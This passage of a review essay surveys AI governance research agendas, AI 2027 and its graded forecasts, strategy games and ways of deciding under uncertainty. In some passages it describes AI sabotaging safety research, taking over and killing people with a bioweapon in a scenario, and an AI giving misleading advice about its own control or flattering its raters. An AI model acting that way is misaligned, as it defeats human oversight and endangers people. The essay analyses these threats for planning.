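An off switch based only on counting chips would become less reliable as algorithms improved, because governments would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing power. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 advanced chips today. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same system would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they could not find every pair. A halt that stopped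 large experiments would slow this improvement, though probably not end it, since researchers can test some ideas on small computers. Governments would have to use the time gained to make AI safe, or find another way to enforce the halt. The team itself says that halting is not a complete strategy.

The threat of sabotage raises a similar problem. Laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what they were doing and interfere. Researchers could ask security specialists whether such a level of security exists. If every defence able to stop terrorists would also prevent foreign intelligence services from seeing inside, the scenario would be unstable.

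Events since 2025 have answered few of these questions. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, no government had to verify that anyone else had stopped.

### Research from inside an AI company

*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), published in May, sets out four research areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does research. The institute is part of Anthropic and uses information that outsiders can't get, such as how customers use the company's models and how much faster its own engineers work. Anthropic assumes that AI will keep getting more powerful, but the agenda makes few claims about superintelligence.

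One of its questions is whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads in each industry, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Suppose AI replaces 400,000 workers in an industry within two years, while other employers can hire only 50,000 of them a year. After two years, 300,000 would still be looking for work. If the change took eight years, other employers could hire workers as fast as AI replaced them. But customers would wait longer for a cheaper service, and companies could get round the limit with freely available models.

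To set such a dial, someone would have to know how many jobs AI was replacing and how quickly people found new ones. Anthropic can observe some of the replacement from how its customers use AI, but it would need employment records from elsewhere to tell how quickly people found new work.

The institute also asks how to measure the speed of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for its own research is an early attempt, but only the company could have produced it, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The institute also wants to know how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would really test the decisions of companies, boards and governments.

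Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) followed in July, with $200 million for outside researchers. The fund has five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how people change jobs, income support for those who lose work, ways to give workers a share of AI's profits, and public investment. Anthropic wants large randomised trials and ambitious pilots, run by universities, research institutes and charities. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, which would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. Grants of this size suit questions that only a large experiment can answer, but the minimum grant is $1 million, so scholars with unusual ideas and small budgets will need to find funding elsewhere.

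Retraining shows why size matters. Suppose a town has 1,000 vacancies and 1,500 people looking for work. Researchers choose 500 of them at random and train them so well that all 500 find jobs. The other 1,000 compete for the remaining 500 vacancies, so half of them find work. In the trial, training appears to raise employment from 50 to 100 per cent, but the town has as many people in work as it would have had without the training.

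If AI destroyed many jobs at once, policymakers would need to know whether training increases total employment or only changes who gets the jobs. Anthropic suggests rapidly expanding selected programmes for jobseekers across a whole American state. Researchers could then compare total employment there with that in similar states. The results would be an imperfect guide to an economy where most people had lost their jobs, because most people would still have jobs during the experiment.

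Anthropic's money also gives it influence over which questions researchers study. A university that hopes for another $20 million has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. But the fund's suggested topics include taxes on computing power and on AI companies' profits, which Anthropic might have to pay. This is some evidence that the company isn't simply serving its own interests. It would be more reassuring if independent reviewers chose the projects and researchers could publish whatever they found. On company data, Anthropic itself asks what tools would let people outside AI companies study how the public uses AI, and an answer would make the rest of its agenda easier to trust.

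### What the agendas assume and leave out

| Agenda | What it holds fixed | Who could answer its questions | Evidence needed | Difficulty it does not resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | AI could radically change welfare, wealth or power this century | Political scientists, economists and AI researchers | Past technologies, models of rivalry, measurements of AI's inputs | How to predict agents more capable than people |
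| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI will replace human researchers | Growth economists, philosophers, lawyers and security specialists | How far thinking can replace experiments | Whether past growth is a guide to far faster growth |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Transformative AI is approaching | Economists | Models, wages, prices and company records | Discoveries that no model includes |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Superintelligence may come soon and is very dangerous | Security, hardware and treaty specialists | Trends in computing, tests of verification | How to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers |
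| Anthropic, May 2026 | AI will become more powerful and spread | Company staff, with outside economists and social scientists | Records of use, surveys, measures of research speed | How publishing the results will change events |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI may displace many workers | Teams able to run large field experiments | Randomised trials and pilots | Whether trials in today's economy apply to a very different one |

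The agendas have more similar origins than the table suggests. Dafoe thanks Bostrom, Flynn, Karnofsky, Ord and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. When several agendas name the same danger, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had never met. These connections also make omissions harder to notice. The economists are the most separate group, and they give income and well-being more prominence than MIRI's team does.

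Some critics reject the starting point of these agendas. Grba notes that many arguments about superintelligence treat thinking as computation, which some brain researchers dispute. He also objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would become superintelligent. He sees no reason why a program built for one purpose would adopt domination as its goal. His objection to Bostrom's account matters for agendas that depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The point about domination is weaker, because a program could seek power as a means to almost any goal. None of these objections affects questions about wages, which depend on what machines do, whether or not they think as people do.

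Grba's criticism of the phrase "human interests" is better. He argues that writers on AI often assume that people's goals are compatible, when history and unequal power set them against each other. An agenda that aims to benefit humanity can contain an unstated choice about which people should gain. A robot army that protects one country threatens its neighbour, and a tax that pays for retraining in Ohio may do nothing for a call-centre worker in Manila. Dafoe does include conflicts of interest under politics, and Anthropic admits that its funding plans are rather centred on the United States.

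He also complains that scholars of existential risk prefer imagined dangers to harms for which there is plenty of evidence. This is fair to MIRI's agenda but much less so to Anthropic's, which covers surveillance and the loss of junior jobs. Dafoe defends the focus on extreme risks by arguing that someone has to study them early. But present harms are also evidence about future ones, and researchers who study only superintelligence miss that evidence. For example, a study of who noticed that the hospital tool was missing most cases of sepsis, who could switch it off and how long that took would help today's patients and show how institutions behave when they depend on a faulty machine.

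### Using AI systems to do the research

Several of these agendas list far more questions than there are people to work on them. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that only dozens of people work full-time on AI macrostrategy, the study of which large questions about the future matter most and what to do about them. To automate some of this work, Forethought wants people to collect examples of good strategic reasoning, build tests of such reasoning, and prepare to spend well over $100 million on running AI systems once they are good enough.

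The aim is to have such systems three to six months earlier than otherwise. This could matter a lot if technology were advancing ten times faster than now, because six months would then bring as much change as five years do today. For example, advice on how to govern robot armies would be much more useful before the armies existed.

Forethought expects AI to be worse at macrostrategy than at programming, because developers have little to train it on. Few people are good at macrostrategy, examples of excellent work are scarce, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check against. One group has asked thoughtful people to rate philosophical and strategic arguments, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times more ratings. An AI system trained on such ratings might also learn to flatter the raters or avoid conclusions they find offensive.

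Even fairly good reviewers would struggle to pick out the sound arguments from a large number of mostly bad ones. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are sound, and reviewers judge each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. They would accept 40 of the sound arguments and 190 of the 950 bad ones, so only 17 per cent of the arguments they accepted would be sound. If they were right 95 per cent of the time, the figure would be 50 per cent. Mathematicians can do much better by using a proof checker, but no program can check an argument about how China would respond to an American laboratory.

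Researchers could still test parts of the work. They could insert mistakes into good arguments and see whether the system finds them. They could give it the same argument twice, once as the user's own and once as an opponent's, to see whether its verdict changes. They could train a system only on text from before 2017 and ask it to divide Flynn's question about a national laboratory into smaller questions. Officials who have since worked on the problem could then judge whether the system found the questions that mattered. This last test would be slow, and success on an old question would not guarantee success on a new one, but it would draw on the practical experience that Flynn's critics thought was missing.

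People would need to be particularly careful with the system's advice on how to control AI. A system with aims of its own could give excellent advice on ninety-nine questions and misleading advice on the one that affected its freedom. Checking a random sample of its answers would probably miss the misleading one, so people would need to check every important answer about controlling AI. It might also be sensible to use several systems from different developers, though systems trained on the same texts could make the same mistake.

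80,000 Hours considers it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy research easily or soon. It credits the field with drawing attention to problems such as the welfare of AI systems, which Anthropic now works on. This is good evidence that macrostrategy research can influence people, but influence is easier to observe than accuracy. An AI system trained to produce macrostrategy that people adopt might therefore become very influential without becoming more accurate.

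## Scenarios, exercises and decisions that do not rest on one forecast

Governments will have to make decisions about advanced AI long before researchers have answered the questions on these agendas. They can still prepare by working out what they would do in several futures. Unlike a forecast, which gives a date or a probability, a scenario describes one way events could unfold, and it can be worth planning for even if unlikely. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which American planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to use AI forecasts the same way, instead of choosing the policy that works best if one date turns out to be right.

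### What detail adds, and how it misleads

A forecaster can predict that robots will do most physical work by 2035 without explaining how. A scenario writer has to explain who builds the robot factories, where their electricity comes from and why local opponents don't stop them. Working out these details can show the writer that two of her beliefs conflict, for example if her story needs a power station built in eighteen months but she thinks such stations take ten years.

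Detail can also make a story easier to believe while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave a higher figure on average. But the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, has an 11 per cent chance of happening as written.

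A scenario built from the likeliest event at every step can leave out strange events that are likely to happen at some point. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the best-known AI scenario, explains why in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). If something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few strange events, although critics would have attacked each one as improbable.

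### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The scenario Lifland worked on is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems have almost taken over programming, and China steals the leading model, which narrows the American lead. By the end of the year, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe. Someone leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

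In the ending the authors thought more likely, the race continues. The AI systems build successors that share their aims, direct a rapidly growing robot economy and, in 2030, kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. The authors added this second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain.

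The authors tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which people would be safe even if two or three extra months were not enough, but everything they wrote seemed unrealistic. The published ending therefore depends partly on luck. A critic who thinks they were too pessimistic can try to write a realistic ending that doesn't.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, questioned the delay in the other ending, where superintelligence arrives in December 2027 but doesn't take over fully until 2030. Lifland answered that the AI would want to be sure it could survive without people, but admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking over below 50 per cent, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Readers who remember mainly the biological weapon are therefore remembering an outcome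 that one of the authors considers less likely than not.

### Grading the predictions

The story gives dates and numbers, so people can check it against events. The AI Futures Project checked its own story in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and again in August. The table gives some of the results.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
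| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In February the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. That figure comes from averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. A plain average gives 75 per cent. In August AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from dropping old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, when scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

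The authors also use the pace to adjust their forecasts. In the story, AI takes over programming about 1.75 years after publication. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, this would take 2.3 years (1.75/0.75) and happen in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would take 2.9 years and happen in early 2028. The calculation assumes that events will keep lagging the story by the same proportion. But the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development, and comparing the early chapters with events hardly tests that.

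The authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would dismiss all its human programmers to keep. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They used the same model with different inputs.

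The newest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

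Forecasters should change their minds a lot when something they gave a 4 per cent chance happens, provided they are sure it happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up in progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI caused half the gain, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

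### Criticisms of the scenario

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He thinks the scenario predicted tasks more than 100 times longer. *AI 2027* had warned that real work might be harder than benchmarks, but people expected a gap of up to tenfold. Task length would have to double only about seven times to close a hundredfold gap, which would matter little if progress were fast enough, but Naam finds that task length in real work is also growing much more slowly than predicted.

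Naam and METR could both be right. A research team might work much faster by giving AI thousands of quarter-hour tasks and doing the rest itself. But the team would still need its people, and the scenario requires AI that can replace them.

Other critics found mistakes in the model of when AI would take over programming. One published graph showed the wrong predicted curve. Progress in the length of programming tasks AI can complete was at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a corrected one. Lifland accepted some criticisms from a blogger called titotal and changed the model, but rejected titotal's view that such exercises have little value.

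Defenders can point to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses. The scenario expected the export limits in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda it predicted did not happen. This is a better record than most people could show, but it is only one scenario, and people remember it because it did well, so a fair test would also include the 2021 scenarios that have been forgotten.

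*AI 2027* has at least encouraged a critic to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Readers may disagree about whether METR's finding already counts against the second prediction, because "meaningfully" is not defined by a threshold. Lifland had hoped for more high-quality rival scenarios. Without them, people may plan for the one vivid scenario they know.

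### Strategy exercises

In a strategy exercise, several people create a scenario together, and none of them controls it. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose what to research and how to deal with their rivals, and facilitators decide what happens as a result. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games. Races made the situation less stable, and players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. Cybersecurity also mattered a lot, because teams could steal a model instead of building one.

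RAND has run crisis games in which players act as the American president's senior advisers. In one, cyberattacks hit the United States, and the players don't know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. Their choices depend heavily on the answer, because retaliation makes sense if a foreign state is responsible, but a runaway AI might be a reason to cooperate with that state.

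Neither game is strong evidence about what real governments would do. Players don't risk their careers or other people's lives, and many come because they already worry about AI. The rules also reflect the designers' beliefs. If the rules make the first team to build superintelligence the winner, teams will race in nearly every game, and repeating the game will add almost nothing new. Designers could learn more by changing the rules in half the games, for example by making it unclear whether the first team gains anything, and seeing whether players still race.

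Exercises are better at revealing what players would lack in a crisis, such as a legal power or a contact in Beijing. Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote after the Second World War that the US Naval War College's games had prepared officers for everything in the Pacific except kamikaze attacks. The games were impressive preparation, but they also show the problem of unawareness, because in decades of play nobody had thought of pilots deliberately crashing their aircraft into ships.

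### Choosing a policy for several futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making, a method for finding policies that do tolerably well across many futures instead of very well in the most likely one. One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy in that future. The scores below are invented, and the average treats the three futures as equally likely.

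| Policy | AI levels off | AI spreads gradually | Explosive growth | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate safeguards | 70 | 64 | 40 | 58 | 30 |
| Strict limits now | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 80 |

Light rules have the best average. Moderate safeguards have the smallest worst-case regret, because they never fall more than 30 points short of the best policy.

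The table also shows which disagreements affect the choice of policy. If the first two futures stay equally likely, light rules have the best average when the chance of explosive growth is below about 37 per cent, and strict limits have the best average when it is above about 65 per cent. A minister who puts that chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent would therefore both choose light rules if they cared only about the average, so they needn't settle their disagreement first.

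If we choose by minimising regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes abolishing all rules, which would score 140 if AI levels off and 0 otherwise. Moderate safeguards could then fall 70 points short of the best score, while the largest regret for light rules would still be 60. The choice would switch to light rules, although abolition is no better than before. The method also gives an absurd future as much influence as a likely one, so someone still has to decide which futures to include in the table.

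For these reasons, regret is more useful for improving a policy than for making the final choice. Light rules fail only if growth is explosive. Suppose the government adds a law that lets a regulator impose strict limits within days. If this lowers the score by 3 points in the first two futures and raises it from 0 to 35 in the third, the average becomes about 70 and the largest regret 25. The new policy beats all three original ones on both measures. Analysts do this on a larger scale by running a plan through thousands of simulated futures, finding the conditions in which it fails, and revising it.

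In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI that can fully automate AI research probably won't arrive in 2027. He still considers a plan bad if it assumes this AI will arrive later, or if it assumes the decisive events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A law that lets a regulator act within days is useful only if the regulator knows when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on triggers suited to each decision. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, because waiting for damage would be too late, while help for workers can wait until economists observe job losses.

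Anthropic's policy contains a trigger of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI's work on AI research rather than more computers or other inputs. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

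People soon disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In August the company said it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might meet the condition imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thought it already had.

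The rule could have prevented some of this by specifying how to treat uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR put the growth in benchmark scores at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The best estimate is just below the line of 2, but a company that acts when there is a serious chance of having reached it should already have acted. Since crossing the line would burden the company, it would also be better for someone outside it to judge whether the line has been crossed.

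A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the government has to start building them when the capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. Many people will think the government is overreacting.

### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022) proposes a way to plan without first settling when advanced AI will arrive. He asks what people should do if the key events happened soon, in a world much like today's, with AI systems built by methods like today's. In one of his examples, a fictional company called Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It thinks it will then have between six months and two years to make the AI safe before someone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky asks which tests and safeguards Magma should use.

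A minister could also use this method to study social effects, by asking what would happen if AI took over most office work by next spring. She might learn that the benefits office could process only a tenth of the new claims, and that changing its software takes two years. She could start fixing this now, which would also help in an ordinary recession.

Karnofsky thinks people can repeat the exercise as technology changes, so that their plans improve as the key events get closer. He does not claim that those events will come soon. The drawback is that planners may get used to today's systems. If superintelligence arrives in twenty years by a different method, safeguards designed for language models may be useless, and a government that has practised only with those safeguards might be slow to notice.

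### When even the sign of the effects is unknown

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a problem that none of these methods removes. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of our acts. In the first, which she calls simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so we can reasonably ignore them. For example, delaying a train by a minute may change who meets whom, and so who is born for centuries afterwards.

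Complex cluelessness arises when there are serious reasons for and against a choice and no clear way to weigh them. A law that slows AI in democracies gives researchers time to make it safe, but may also let a dictatorship take the lead. Suppose the law brings a benefit of 10 in the next few decades and then either a gain or a loss of 1,000 in the distant future. If the chance of the gain is 50 per cent, the distant effects cancel out in expectation, and the law's expected value is +10. But if a minister can say only that the chance is between 45 and 55 per cent, the expected value could be anywhere from −90 to +110, and she can't tell whether to expect more good than harm from the law.

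Testing policies across scenarios may not help someone choose between them. Every policy's score could leave out a distant effect far larger than any difference between the policies. In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the problem is made worse by unawareness, meaning that people have not thought of most of the ways their acts could affect the distant future. He argued that they therefore can't justify even a range of estimates narrow enough to show which act is better overall.

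One reply is that the minister should pick her best single estimate anyway, but if she has no evidence for 51 per cent over 49 per cent, her decision is arbitrary, however exact the calculation. At 51 per cent the distant effects are worth +20 and she should pass the law, while at 49 per cent they are worth −20 and she should not.

Another reply is that governments are not trying to maximise value over all of time. A minister responsible for wages and safety over the next thirty years can still use the table. This answers the objection for most public policy, but not for a foundation that exists to benefit the distant future. Some philosophers suggest that even such a foundation could set aside the effects it is clueless about and act on the rest. It could then help people now, but it would be ignoring what it considers most important, and its choice could depend on how it grouped the effects.

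A society could also try to keep later generations able to change course. Avoiding extinction and lock-in would help only if those generations were likely to use their freedom well, and someone who thinks we can't predict long-term effects at all may doubt that too. But believing that people who know more will choose somewhat better is easier than saying now what they should choose. Someone who believes this has a reason to prefer laws that people can repeal to ones they can't, even without predicting the long-term effects of either.
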